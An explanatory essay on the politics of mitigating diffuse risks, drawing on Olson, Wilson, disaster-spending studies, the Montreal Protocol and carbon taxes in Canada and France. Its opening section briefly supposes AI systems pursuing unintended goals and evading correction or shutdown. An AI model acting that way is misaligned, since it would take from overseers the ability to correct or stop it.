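# Why support for costly action against climate change, AI and other diffuse technological risks varies

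## Diffuse risks and the four conditions compared

A diffuse risk is one whose harm is spread over so many people, countries and years that no single group bears most of it. Climate change is the best-known example. Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which stays in the atmosphere for centuries and warms the whole planet, wherever the fuel was burned. A driver in Ohio gets the full benefit of a trip, but the tiny harm it adds through future floods and droughts is spread across everyone on earth, including people not yet born.

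Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer and more disputed example. The fear is that developers will build systems that pursue goals nobody intended and are capable enough to evade attempts to correct them or switch them off. Researchers disagree widely about how likely this is. If it happened, the harm would spread beyond the developer's customers and country, while the gains from building such systems go first to the companies that sell them and the people who use them.

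Mitigation means action that lowers the chance or the size of a harm before it happens. Replacing a coal plant with wind turbines is mitigation, whereas building a sea wall is adaptation and rebuilding a flooded town is repair. For AI, mitigation includes testing a system for dangerous behaviour before release and holding it back if the tests go badly. In both climate and AI mitigation, somebody pays now, and the benefit is that a harm does not occur.

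"Support" can mean what respondents tell a pollster, how heavily an issue weighs when they vote (its salience), or what legislatures enact and then keep. These can differ widely. *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, a 1998 essay on American environmental law by the political scientist R. Shep Melnick, cites polls in which about 70% of Americans agreed by 1989 that environmental standards "cannot be too high" and that improvement must continue regardless of cost. Yet nearly every Congress of the 1980s considered amendments to the Clean Air Act, and none passed until 1990. In 1994 almost half of respondents thought environmental laws did not go far enough, but voters that year gave Congress to the Republicans. By early 1996 Republican pollsters were warning that attacks on environmental programmes were hurting the party. The public had supported environmental protection throughout, but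 that support carried political weight only once the threat to it was visible.

### Four conditions

Many things affect whether support turns into lasting law, including personalities and luck. Four conditions recur often enough to be worth checking in every case.

**A known solution** is a measure that experts agree would remove most of the risk, using technology that exists or nearly exists. It lets a legislature write a specific rule and lets voters compare what they would give up with what they would gain. When there is no known solution, opponents can reasonably argue that the sacrifice may achieve nothing, and supporters disagree about what to ask for. Climate change partly meets this condition, since engineers know how to generate electricity with little carbon, but cutting emissions from cement and long-haul flights is harder. For AI, researchers have no agreed method of guaranteeing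 that a system more capable than its overseers will do what they intend.

**Legible costs** are costs that the people who bear them can see and trace to the policy, such as a line on a fuel bill. Political scientists call the wider idea traceability, meaning whether and how voters connect legislators' actions with what happens to them. *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives* credits the idea to R. Douglas Arnold and notes that researchers have seldom tested it, despite its prominence. If the idea is right, it works against mitigation. *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025) makes the familiar point that legislators must publicise their work because most people cannot otherwise trace a policy to their own representative. Drivers notice a fuel tax at every fill-up without any publicity, but politicians have to explain that a policy prevented a flood. Politicians therefore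 have a reason to prefer measures whose costs are hidden in general prices, even where a visible measure would be cheaper overall.

**The relative cost of safety** is how much more a safer system costs, or how much less it can do, than the less safe system it would replace. For AI, this is usually called the alignment tax. Firms may switch with little prompting if the gap is close to zero. But when the gap is large, the first firm to switch loses business to its rivals, and governments worry that their countries would lose business to others in the same way, so both wait for a rule that also binds their competitors.

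**The strength of opposing interests** is the condition with the longest literature behind it, and most of that literature starts from one book.

### Why ten firms can outweigh 130 million households

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that a group will not necessarily press for a policy that would benefit it, and that a bigger group will not necessarily press harder, even if every member is rational and self-interested. A member of a very large group who gives money or time loses all that she gives but barely changes the outcome, and if the others succeed, she benefits whether she gave or not. So she gives nothing. Every other member reasons the same way, and the group does not act.

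Olson thought a group could overcome this problem through coercion, such as compulsory union membership, or through a separate reward that only contributors receive. He insisted that the problem remains even when the whole group agrees on the goal and how to reach it, which is one reason why a large majority can support action in polls without any law being passed. In a small group, one member's share of the gain may be big enough to justify acting, though the group will usually still do less than would be best for its members, and the larger members tend to do more than their share.

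Suppose a safety measure is worth $100 a year to each of 130 million households and costs each of ten firms $1 billion a year. The households gain $13 billion a year and the firms lose $10 billion, so the country is $3 billion better off, but each firm has ten million times as much at stake as each household.

Suppose that a $50 million lobbying campaign would cut the measure's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. That cut is worth $200 million to a single firm, so the firm would pay for the whole campaign even if the other nine gave nothing. If the households could buy a 20-point increase at the same price, it would cost them less than 40 cents each and be worth $20 to each. But a household that gave $100 by itself would raise the chance by only 0.00004 of a percentage point. That increase is worth about four thousandths of a cent to the household, which is less than the value of the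 time it would spend reading a newspaper article about the bill.

The arithmetic is sound on its assumptions, but those assumptions do not always hold. In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray model lobbying whose cost rises faster than the effort put in. If doubling one's effort at least quadruples its cost, larger groups are more effective whatever the prize, because a given amount of effort costs less in total when more people share it. This seems to fit letters, marches and volunteering well but cash poorly, since a firm's second million costs it about as much as its first. Even when costs rise more slowly, large groups can win in the model if the prize is sufficiently public, meaning that members do not have to divide it up. A stable climate is almost entirely public in this sense.

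However, environmentalists did organise. The Sierra Club, an American conservation group, had 180,000 members in 1980 and about 553,000 a decade later. Melnick attributes some of the growth of such groups to calendars and discounts (Olson's separate rewards), but more of it to people's belief in the cause. Activists could also influence legislators without organising everyone. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader labelled legislators' votes as for or against the consumer, and environmental groups copied him with the "Dirty Dozen", a list of the worst offenders in Congress. Legislators came to fear being labelled in this way. But the method had limits. Greg Wetstone, a campaigner with the Natural Resources Defense Council, said his side won when the media paid attention and lost when the issue was technical or was negotiated in private.

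The firms on the other side may not be united either. Melnick draws on Robert Leone's observation that a regulation raises the market price for all producers alike but raises their costs unequally. A firm whose costs rise by less than the price gains from the rule and has reason to defend it. In 1977 producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States joined environmentalists in backing a requirement that power plants fit scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur from smoke, because the alternative was for plants to buy cleaner western coal. Melnick thinks such allies were usually junior partners and could not have won alone. Olson's argument still explains why supporters of a diffuse benefit start at a large disadvantage, which they need attention, conviction or a split among their opponents to overcome.

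### Wilson's grid

The political scientist James Q. Wilson used Olson's insight about groups to sort policies by whether their costs and benefits each fall on a few people or on many. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Sverker Gustavsson, 1980) sets out the version in Wilson's texts of 1973 and 1974. The names in the table below come from Wilson's later book *The Politics of Regulation* (1980).

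| Costs fall on | Benefits go to | Wilson's name | Example | Politics to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Few | Interest group politics | Employers and unions disputing what counts as an unfair labour practice | Both sides organise, strike a bargain and keep trying to reopen it |
| Many | Few | Client politics | A subsidy for one product | Beneficiaries lobby quietly and those who pay hardly notice |
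| Few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | US car-safety laws of the 1960s | Opponents organise first, and supporters need someone to rouse the public |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Pensions funded by broad taxes | Few lobbies form, and ideas about the proper role of government matter more |

Safety rules for a handful of AI developers belong in the third row, as do emission limits on power companies. A politician who takes up such a cause has much to gain from publicity. Gustavsson reports Wilson's warning that campaigners then fix on a villain, see compromise as betrayal, and choose a remedy based as much on the needs of the campaign as on any analysis of the problem. That danger is greatest where there is no known solution to limit what the drafters propose.

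Climate policy can occupy almost any row, depending on the instrument. A fuel tax spreads its costs over everyone who drives or heats a home, though it also hits fuel producers hard. A subsidy for solar panels gives a few firms a large benefit at taxpayers' expense. The categories in *The Politics of Regulation* are therefore less fixed than they first appear. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter on political analysis, develops this into a formal objection, arguing that who bears the costs is itself a product of politics and so cannot also be its independent cause. The chapter's own version of the grid instead classifies cases by whether each side has an effective organisation.

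Gustavsson had a different complaint, that the costs and benefits of a policy depend on what it is compared with. In Sweden, he noted, a progressive income tax takes from the few and gives to the many when compared with no tax. But when people debate cutting a marginal rate from 65% to 60%, they see the cut as a gift to a few at the majority's expense. This bears on whether climate laws last, because the comparison also shifts once a law has been in force for some years. Firms that have built factories around the law would lose from repeal, so they become a small group with a large stake in keeping it.

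Wilson distinguished new policies from amendments to old ones. He thought new policies usually need a dramatic event, unusual leadership or a slow change in ideas, and that organised groups can seldom bring these about alone. Once a policy is in place, the ordinary balance of gains and losses shapes later changes. Marver Bernstein had offered a more pessimistic account in 1955, in which public attention fades after a law passes and the regulator gradually comes to side with the industry. According to Melnick, American reformers of the 1960s and 1970s knew this theory and tried to prevent that outcome by writing strict deadlines and a right for citizens to sue into their environmental statutes. He judges that they largely succeeded.

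### Paying before the harm

Neither Olson's logic nor Wilson's grid depends on when the costs and benefits arrive. The costs of mitigation come first, often decades before the benefits, and there is good evidence on how voters respond to a smaller version of this problem.

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra studied the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they collected the vote for the president's party, the damage from storms, floods, fires and earthquakes, and federal spending over the three years before the election on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control. They compared each county with itself over time, so that a permanently Republican or flood-prone county could not distort the result, and they adjusted for anything that affected the whole country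 in a given year.

Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. Raising that spending from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's vote share in a county by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The effect of preparedness spending was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The federal government spent much as these incentives would suggest, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

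Preparedness spending did reduce damage. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a 1% rise in this spending over two election cycles cut damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so an extra $6.7 million prevented about $49 million of damage, or about $7 per dollar spent, within a single four-year cycle. Counting later years as well, with a 4% interest rate and defences that lose 6% of their value annually, they put the total at about $15 per dollar. Both figures are averages over projects that governments chose to fund. If officials chose the most urgent work first, the next dollar would save less, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge. The savings would have to be much smaller, though, before further spending stopped being worthwhile.

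Several obvious explanations for why voters ignore such a bargain fit the evidence poorly. Voters gave no more credit for projects begun and finished within one presidential term than for others, so confusion over which president to thank is probably not the main reason. Nor did they give more credit for bigger projects. Spending in the final year before an election had much the same effect as spending over three years, which counts against simple forgetfulness. Voters responded only to relief paid directly to individuals, and not to collective relief such as clearing debris. That is discouraging for mitigation, which is nearly always collective. But only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether direct payments would make prevention popular.

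Gasper and Reeves (2011), using elections for governor and president from 1970 to 2006, found that voters punish incumbents for severe weather damage but respond far more strongly to what officials do about it. However, voters begin judging officials' actions only once the storm has arrived. A bad enough disaster can temporarily lead them to support preparing for the next one. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, mostly for levees far from the big cities. In New Orleans, concern about flooding faded quickly. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding; by mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named flood protection as the top concern. The two questions differ, so the real drop was probably smaller than it looks.

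Healy and Malhotra found one hint that governments can make prevention visible without a catastrophe. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. The Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in those counties between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere. They call this result only suggestive, since the chosen communities may have differed from the rest in other ways.

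Flood defence is an easy test of support for prevention. Flood damage is local, familiar and recurrent, and many of the people who pay for a levee will live behind it. By contrast, most of the benefit of one country's emission cuts goes to foreigners and later generations. Loss of control over AI has no record of past disasters from which to calculate a saving of $7 or $15 per dollar spent, so a politician who asks voters to pay for prevention must also ask them to trust a forecast.

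## The ozone layer: the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and solvents. They are stable enough to reach the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, because it takes an oxygen atom from one, passes it to a loose oxygen atom and can then react again. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat explains that over Antarctica, clouds that form in extreme cold speed up this process, and a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps the cold air. Ozone filters out ultraviolet radiation, so losing it leads to more skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage.

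### From spray cans to a treaty

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this hypothesis in 1974, before anyone had observed any loss of ozone. The United States then accounted for almost half of world CFC use, and roughly half of American use was in spray cans. Many Americans stopped buying the cans before any law required it. Manufacturers also found that pumps and hydrocarbon gases such as butane were cheaper. In 1978 the government banned CFC propellants in nearly all spray cans.

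The remaining uses were harder to replace. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it was considering limits on them, but it dropped the idea after Ronald Reagan became president. The chemical industry held that governments should do nothing until somebody had measured significant depletion, according to a 1981 article in the magazine *Regulation*. World production, which had fallen after the ban, began to rise again.

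In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. This ozone "hole" alarmed the public, but its cause was still in dispute in September 1987, when 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that used few CFCs could delay these steps by ten years.

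Governments soon tightened the limits. In 1990, they agreed in London to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. The London meeting also created a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs of complying. It began with $160 million for three years, and donors promised up to $80 million more if China and India, which had stayed outside the treaty, joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

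### Why DuPont changed sides

Five American companies made CFCs in 1987. The largest, DuPont, made about half of US output and a quarter of the world's. By Olson's reasoning, a handful of firms with so much at stake were ideally placed to lobby, and for a decade they did. In a 1975 newspaper advertisement, DuPont had promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were harming health by damaging the ozone layer, but it spent the following years arguing that no such evidence existed.

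The shift began in 1986, when the main American industry group, which represented both makers and users of CFCs, supported an international limit on CFC growth. DuPont backed a limit too. One motive was fear of a purely American law. An environmental group had sued the EPA to force it to regulate, and members of Congress were drafting bills. A law that bound only American firms would have lost them customers to European rivals such as ICI, whereas a treaty would bind those rivals too.

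DuPont still resisted a complete phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone was already thinning over the populated northern latitudes, and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. DuPont had a scientist on the panel, which made the findings hard to dismiss. Nine days after the report, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

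Evidence probably explains the timing of DuPont's announcement better than profit does, but profit explains why the company could accept the decision. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. The likely substitutes were more complex chemicals that a large research company was well placed to make, and they would sell at a higher price. Limits on CFCs also made the remaining supply more valuable. The EPA expected this to bring producers billions of dollars in windfall profits, which was one reason Congress began to tax CFCs in 1990. This is an example of Leone's point that a regulation can raise a firm's prices by more than its costs. Oil companies have no comparable substitute to sell, so they have fought climate laws.

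### What consumers paid

Most households never noticed the cost. A refrigerator contained roughly a kilogram of CFCs, most of it in the insulating foam. The 1990 tax was $1.37 a pound. Congress at first exempted the foam, but even taxing all the CFCs in a refrigerator at the full rate would have added only about $3 to a price of several hundred dollars. HFC-134a, which replaced CFCs in most refrigerators and cars, was expected to cost three to five times as much per kilogram. That was a large increase for bulk buyers of the chemical, but a small part of the price of a refrigerator or car.

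Owners of older cars fared worse because their air conditioners still needed CFCs. By 1995 the tax had reached $5.35 a pound, and US production for most uses ended that year. CFC coolant became so expensive that smugglers brought it in through Miami. This visible cost provoked a reaction. Arizona's legislature passed a law that year purporting to allow CFC manufacture within the state, and Tom DeLay, a Republican leader in the House of Representatives, introduced a bill to cancel the phase-out. The bill failed. By then the chemical companies had built plants to make the substitutes, so they had little reason to want CFCs back.

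### Was the solution already known?

The world acted on spray cans in 1978 because substitutes were ready. People who contrast ozone with harder problems often explain the action on ozone as a whole this way, but for the other uses in 1987 that explanation was at best half true, according to Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003).

Chemists had identified most of the candidate substitutes by the late 1970s. HFC-134a was one of them, but nobody had a commercial process for making it or had completed the long-term toxicity tests, and it did not mix with the lubricating oils in existing compressors. DuPont had worked on such compounds after 1975 but largely stopped around 1980, when the threat of regulation receded. It stopped because no customer would pay several times as much for a coolant that worked no better, unless the law took the cheaper one off the market. In 1986,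 with regulation likely again, DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if the incentives were right.

After the signing, progress in replacing CFCs was much faster than the industry had predicted. Rival chemical companies shared the cost of toxicity testing. Factories were producing the substitute HFC-134a by the early 1990s, and carmakers switched their new models to it within a few years. Progress among firms that used CFCs was more surprising. Electronics companies had called CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning circuit boards, almost irreplaceable. In January 1988 the telephone company AT&T announced that a cleaner derived partly from citrus peel could replace much of it. Other manufacturers found a way to solder that left nothing to clean.

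Parson gives much of the credit to the expert panels that the protocol set up to report on what was technically feasible. Many of the experts were engineers from the affected industries. Before 1987, outsiders had no good way to check a company's claim that it could not do without CFCs. Once every company faced the same deadline, their engineers had reason to find alternatives and tell the panels about them. Governments used the panels' reports to justify tighter limits, which led engineers to look for more alternatives.

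DuPont stopped its research when regulation receded and resumed it when regulation returned, which is fairly good evidence that the rules mattered. We can't know what would have happened without the treaty, though, and the discovery of the hole might have pushed some firms to act anyway. In 1987 engineers could already name the compounds they needed to test and estimate how long the work would take, so negotiators could choose a percentage cut and a date with some confidence. Setting a deadline would have been much riskier if nobody had known which compounds to test.

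### Montreal and Kyoto

Ten years after the Montreal Protocol, governments meeting in Kyoto agreed to limit the greenhouse gas emissions of rich countries. Ozone depletion and climate change are both diffuse risks that no country can remove alone. Yet the US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously, but in 1997 it voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty of the kind then being negotiated.

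The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States supported the Montreal Protocol but not the Kyoto Protocol mainly because of the balance of costs and benefits to itself. In 1988 the EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly from skin cancer deaths avoided by 2165. If the United States made the cuts alone, the cost would be the same and the benefit would still be $1,373 billion. For Kyoto, the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer put American costs at about $325 billion and American benefits at about $12 billion, even if every party complied.

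On these figures, the United States had reason to act whatever other countries did. Montreal was therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, where each country does best by leaving the effort to others although all would gain from a binding deal. Sunstein thinks climate change may well be one, and that a well-designed treaty would benefit the world. He says American officials of both parties saw Kyoto as a bad bargain, but he does not endorse the estimates behind that view, and he cites critics who think such studies understate the benefits of preventing climate change.

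*Doomsday Déjà vu*, an attack on the protocol from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, claims that the threat was much less serious than people had said and that the costs were substantial. The Center for Progressive Reform's *a(broad) perspective* quotes a later EPA estimate of $20 in American health benefits for every dollar spent, whereas the 1988 figures imply $170, though the two estimates may not cover the same measures. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits tenfold in 1988, they would still have been 17 times the cost with everyone taking part, and more than six times the cost if the United States had acted alone.

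It is less certain whether such calculations drove the decision. The United States was already pressing for a near-total phase-out in late 1986, before the EPA had finished its analysis. The economics seems to have mattered most in 1987, during a fight inside the Reagan administration. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. An analysis by the president's economic advisers helped the supporters of a treaty win. Even that analysis was not purely selfish, since Sunstein acknowledges in a footnote that its low discount rate, which gave substantial weight to harms far in the future, implied some generosity, though only towards later generations of Americans.

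Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, note that Britain was slow to accept limits on CFCs but later supported limits on greenhouse gases. National interest helps to explain the difference. In 1987 the British company ICI was a large exporter of CFCs. In the 1990s British power companies switched from coal to cheaper gas for reasons that had little to do with the climate, and the switch made Britain's Kyoto target easy to meet.

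Daniel Magraw (2008), then president of the Center for International Environmental Law, objected that the comparison played down how different the two problems were. Climate change comes from a far broader range of activities than ozone depletion and takes a far broader range of measures to address. This partly restates Sunstein's point, since the breadth of the activities is one reason the costs were so high. It also means that better drafting alone could not have made Kyoto resemble Montreal.

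### Making it costly to stay out

The treaty's benefits to the United States exceeded its costs, but that does not explain why nearly every other government joined. Many poor countries with darker-skinned populations faced less risk from skin cancer, and any country could benefit from a restored ozone layer while continuing to make cheap CFCs. Factories might also have moved to countries outside the treaty, which economists call leakage.

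The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that trade restrictions solved both problems. Members agreed to stop buying CFCs from non-members, then to stop selling CFCs to them, and later to stop importing refrigerators and other goods containing CFCs from them. The value of joining therefore depended on how many others had joined.

Suppose joining costs a country $10 million a year more than it gains from its own cuts. The country trades CFCs and related goods with 100 others, and its trade with each is worth $300,000 a year. If 20 of them are members, joining saves $6 million of trade with members but loses $24 million of trade with non-members, so the country stays out. If 80 are members, joining saves $24 million and loses $6 million. The $18 million difference exceeds the $10 million cost, so the country joins. Joining becomes worthwhile once 67 of the others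 are members, and each additional member makes staying out less attractive for the rest.

Such a treaty can also fail if too few countries join at the start. The protocol therefore came into force only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. The threat to restrict trade with non-members was believable because carrying it out protected members' own manufacturers from cheaper competitors who still used CFCs. Some writers want to copy the device for AI.

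Barrett's evidence is mostly indirect, because governments seldom need to carry out a threat that works. China and India joined after the trade rules were in place and the London meeting had offered them money, so their decisions cannot show which mattered more. The two accounts are still compatible, since Sunstein explains why the United States led and Barrett explains why countries with less to gain followed. Trade restrictions of this kind would be much harder to apply to carbon dioxide, because almost every traded good takes energy to make and customs officers cannot detect the emissions by inspecting the goods.

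### The ozone layer in 2026 and the Kigali Amendment

Every country has ratified the protocol, and the Ozone Secretariat says that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The chemicals already in the air take decades to break down. The World Meteorological Organization reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that their level in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, relative to levels before the hole appeared.

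UN scientists published the executive summary of their newest ozone assessment in 2026 and planned to release the full report at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). In the previous edition, from 2022, they expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if governments kept their policies in place.

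This trend is hard to judge from single years. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979. An unusually strong polar vortex caused most of the difference. A NASA scientist says in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that the 2026 hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels.

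A more lasting concern is that the treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products. Governments assumed that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that these emissions are slowing the ozone layer's repair. Together with debris from spacecraft, they could delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

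Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the family of substitutes that includes HFC-134a, do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the protocol to cut HFC use by 80% or more over the following three decades. The 2022 assessment estimated that the amendment would avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, as the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) reports.

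Much of the politics of the Montreal Protocol recurred with its Kigali Amendment on HFCs. Honeywell and Chemours, a 2015 DuPont spin-off, held patents on HFC replacements and lobbied for the amendment. Poorer countries received later deadlines and help from the protocol's fund, which the parties replenished in November 2026 with $695 million for 2027–2029, just over half of it new money. A ban on trade in HFCs with non-members takes effect in 2033. The US Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour, although most Republicans opposed other climate measures at the time.

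Support was still narrower than for the original treaty. According to WMO, 164 parties had ratified the amendment by September 2025. Malta, the last of the 27 EU countries to ratify, did so only around the start of 2026. Compliance is also uncertain for HFC-23, one of the most potent of the gases, because atmospheric measurements do not match the emissions countries report. At their 2026 meeting in Kigali, the parties responded by asking for more research and encouraging governments to share data voluntarily.

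## Carbon taxes: Canada, France and Washington State

A carbon tax is easier for households to notice than the cost of replacing CFCs was, because it works by changing prices that people see every week. The government charges a fixed sum for each tonne of carbon dioxide that a fuel releases when burned. Fuel companies pay the tax and pass the cost on to customers, so petrol, heating gas and coal power become more expensive relative to cleaner alternatives.

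Economists favour a carbon tax because it encourages the cheapest cuts in emissions without anyone having to identify them in advance. Suppose one factory can cut its emissions for $30 a tonne and another for $150. A rule that makes each factory cut one tonne costs $180 in total. Under a tax of $80 a tonne, the first factory saves money by cutting and the second by paying the tax. If the first cuts two tonnes, emissions fall by as much as under the rule, but the cuts cost $60.

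In January 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* published a statement calling for a rising carbon tax, which 3,354 American economists eventually signed. They wanted the government to return all the revenue to households in equal payments. The tax alone takes a larger share of income from poorer people, because they spend more of their income on fuel. But they buy less fuel than richer people, so an equal payment leaves most of them better off.

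### What C$80 a tonne cost a family

Canada adopted a design close to this one. Burning a litre of petrol releases greenhouse gases equivalent to about 2.2 kg of carbon dioxide. At C$80 a tonne, or 8 cents a kilogram, that adds 17.6 cents to the price of a litre. This matches the rate for the year from April 2024 in the Government of Canada's *Fuel charge rates*.

An Ontario couple with two children who burned 2,000 litres of petrol a year and heated their home with 2,200 cubic metres of natural gas would have paid a carbon charge of C$352 on the petrol and, at 15.25 cents per cubic metre, C$336 on the gas. Their rebate that year was C$1,120, which left C$432 to cover whatever the charge added to the price of groceries and other goods. The rebate depended on the province, the size of the family and whether it lived in a rural area, but not on how much fuel it used. If the couple had burned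 500 litres less petrol, they would have saved C$88 in charges and still received C$1,120.

The Government of Canada's *Canada Carbon Rebate amounts for 2024-25* (2024) estimates that the average Ontario household would pay C$869, including higher prices for other goods, and get back C$1,124, a net gain of C$255. The estimated average gain in Alberta was C$723. Rebates in both provinces that year included an adjustment for proceeds from earlier years.

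Conservative politicians said the policy took more from people than it returned. National Observer (2024), a Canadian news outlet, called this claim false, but the answer depends on which effects are counted. The Parliamentary Budget Officer, an independent analyst, estimated that most households received more in rebates than they paid in charges, but that many would lose overall once he included the policy's effects on wages and investment income. In 2024 his office admitted that it had mistakenly included the effects of a separate carbon price on industry, and its corrected estimate of the loss was smaller. Neither calculation included the benefit of less climate damage.

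### Canada drops one carbon price and keeps the other

The federal charge began in April 2019 at C$20 a tonne, or 4.4 cents a litre, in provinces without an adequate carbon price of their own. It rose every year and was scheduled to reach C$170 a tonne in 2030, which would have added 37.4 cents a litre, according to the Government of the Northwest Territories' *Carbon Tax Rates by Fuel Type*.

Justin Trudeau's Liberal Party won the most seats in the 2019 and 2021 elections while the charge was in force. Political opposition to the charge then grew as inflation rose. Pierre Poilievre, who became Conservative leader in 2022, campaigned on the slogan "axe the tax". In October 2023, Trudeau suspended the charge on home heating oil for three years. Heating oil was most common in the Atlantic provinces, where his party held many seats. Premiers elsewhere demanded the same relief for natural gas.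 The exemption made it harder for the government to keep arguing that the policy left most families better off financially.

Mark Carney replaced Trudeau on 14 March 2025 and cancelled the consumer charge the same day, as MoneySense's *Why Canada is ending the consumer price on carbon* (2025) reports. The charge ended on 1 April, when it had been due to rise again. The government began paying a final rebate on 22 April, six days before the Liberals won an election. In May it proposed to repeal the charge permanently, according to the Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price from Canadian law* (2025).

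Canada kept its carbon price on large industrial emitters. Under most of the industrial systems, a factory pays only for emissions above a standard set for its industry, but it saves the full price on each tonne it cuts. The average cost is therefore low, and no household receives a bill for it. *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (Government of Canada, 2025) cites independent estimates that industrial pricing contributes more to the country's climate targets than any other single policy. Keeping this price while dropping the one voters could see fits the idea that visible costs are politically dangerous, but industrial firms also had less reason to fight a price that spared most of their emissions.

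### Rebates that people did not notice

Supporters of the Canadian design expected the rebates to win people over. The political scientist Matto Mildenberger and three colleagues tested this in *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (2022). They surveyed the same Canadians up to five times between February 2019, just before the charge began, and May 2020. The panel covered Ontario and Saskatchewan, where the federal charge and rebate applied, and three provinces that had their own carbon prices at the start. Of the 3,313 people who answered the first survey, 899 completed all five.

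By July 2019 nearly everyone in Ontario and Saskatchewan had filed a tax return and so received the rebate, but only 55% of respondents in Ontario and 75% in Saskatchewan knew they had received it. On average, respondents in Ontario guessed that the rebate was C$149, when the true average was C$217, and those in Saskatchewan guessed C$268, when it was C$444. Over the whole period, support for carbon pricing stayed within two points of its starting level in Ontario and rose by five points in Saskatchewan, to 32%.

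To test whether knowing the size of the rebate would increase support, the researchers showed a random half of 605 respondents a mock-up of their own tax return with the correct rebate on it. These respondents raised their estimates of the rebate but did not become more supportive of carbon pricing. They also became more likely to think that the rebate failed to cover what they paid, a shift concentrated among Conservative voters. The mock-up did not show how much the charge cost them, so anyone who imagined a large cost could still conclude that they were losing money.

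Switzerland has returned part of its carbon tax to residents since 2008 as a discount on health insurance, worth 5.35 francs a month in 2019. In a survey of 1,050 residents, 85% did not know they received it. The researchers asked half the sample to fetch their insurance forms and then showed them where the discount appears. Support for the existing tax rose modestly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but support for a higher tax did not change. In June 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised both the tax and the rebate.

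Neither country had made its rebate easy to notice. Canada first paid it as a credit on one adult's tax return. It later moved to quarterly payments, but in February 2024 the government was still encouraging banks to label the deposits consistently. A regular, clearly labelled payment from the start might have worked better. The Canadian panel also ended when the price was only C$30 a tonne, so it did not measure how people reacted to the larger charges and rebates that followed.

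### France: a tax without a dividend

France introduced its carbon tax in 2014 at €7 a tonne. By 2018 the rate was €44.60, or roughly 10 cents on a litre of petrol, and the government planned to raise it to €86.20 by 2022. Most of the growing revenue went into the general budget. World oil prices were also rising in 2018, so drivers faced two increases at once. Emmanuel Macron's government had recently abolished the general wealth tax.

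An online petition against fuel prices grew into the yellow vest movement, named after the safety vests that French drivers must carry. On 17 November 2018 more than 280,000 people blocked roads and roundabouts across France. In early December the government suspended and then cancelled the carbon tax increase planned for January, and froze the tax at its 2018 rate.

In February and March 2019, while the Yellow Vest protests continued, Douenne and Fabre asked 3,002 French adults whether they would support a higher carbon tax if it came with a dividend (*Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs*, 2020). The proposal was a further tax of €50 a tonne, which would add 11 cents to a litre of petrol, and an annual payment of €110 to each adult. 10% approved of it and 70% were against.

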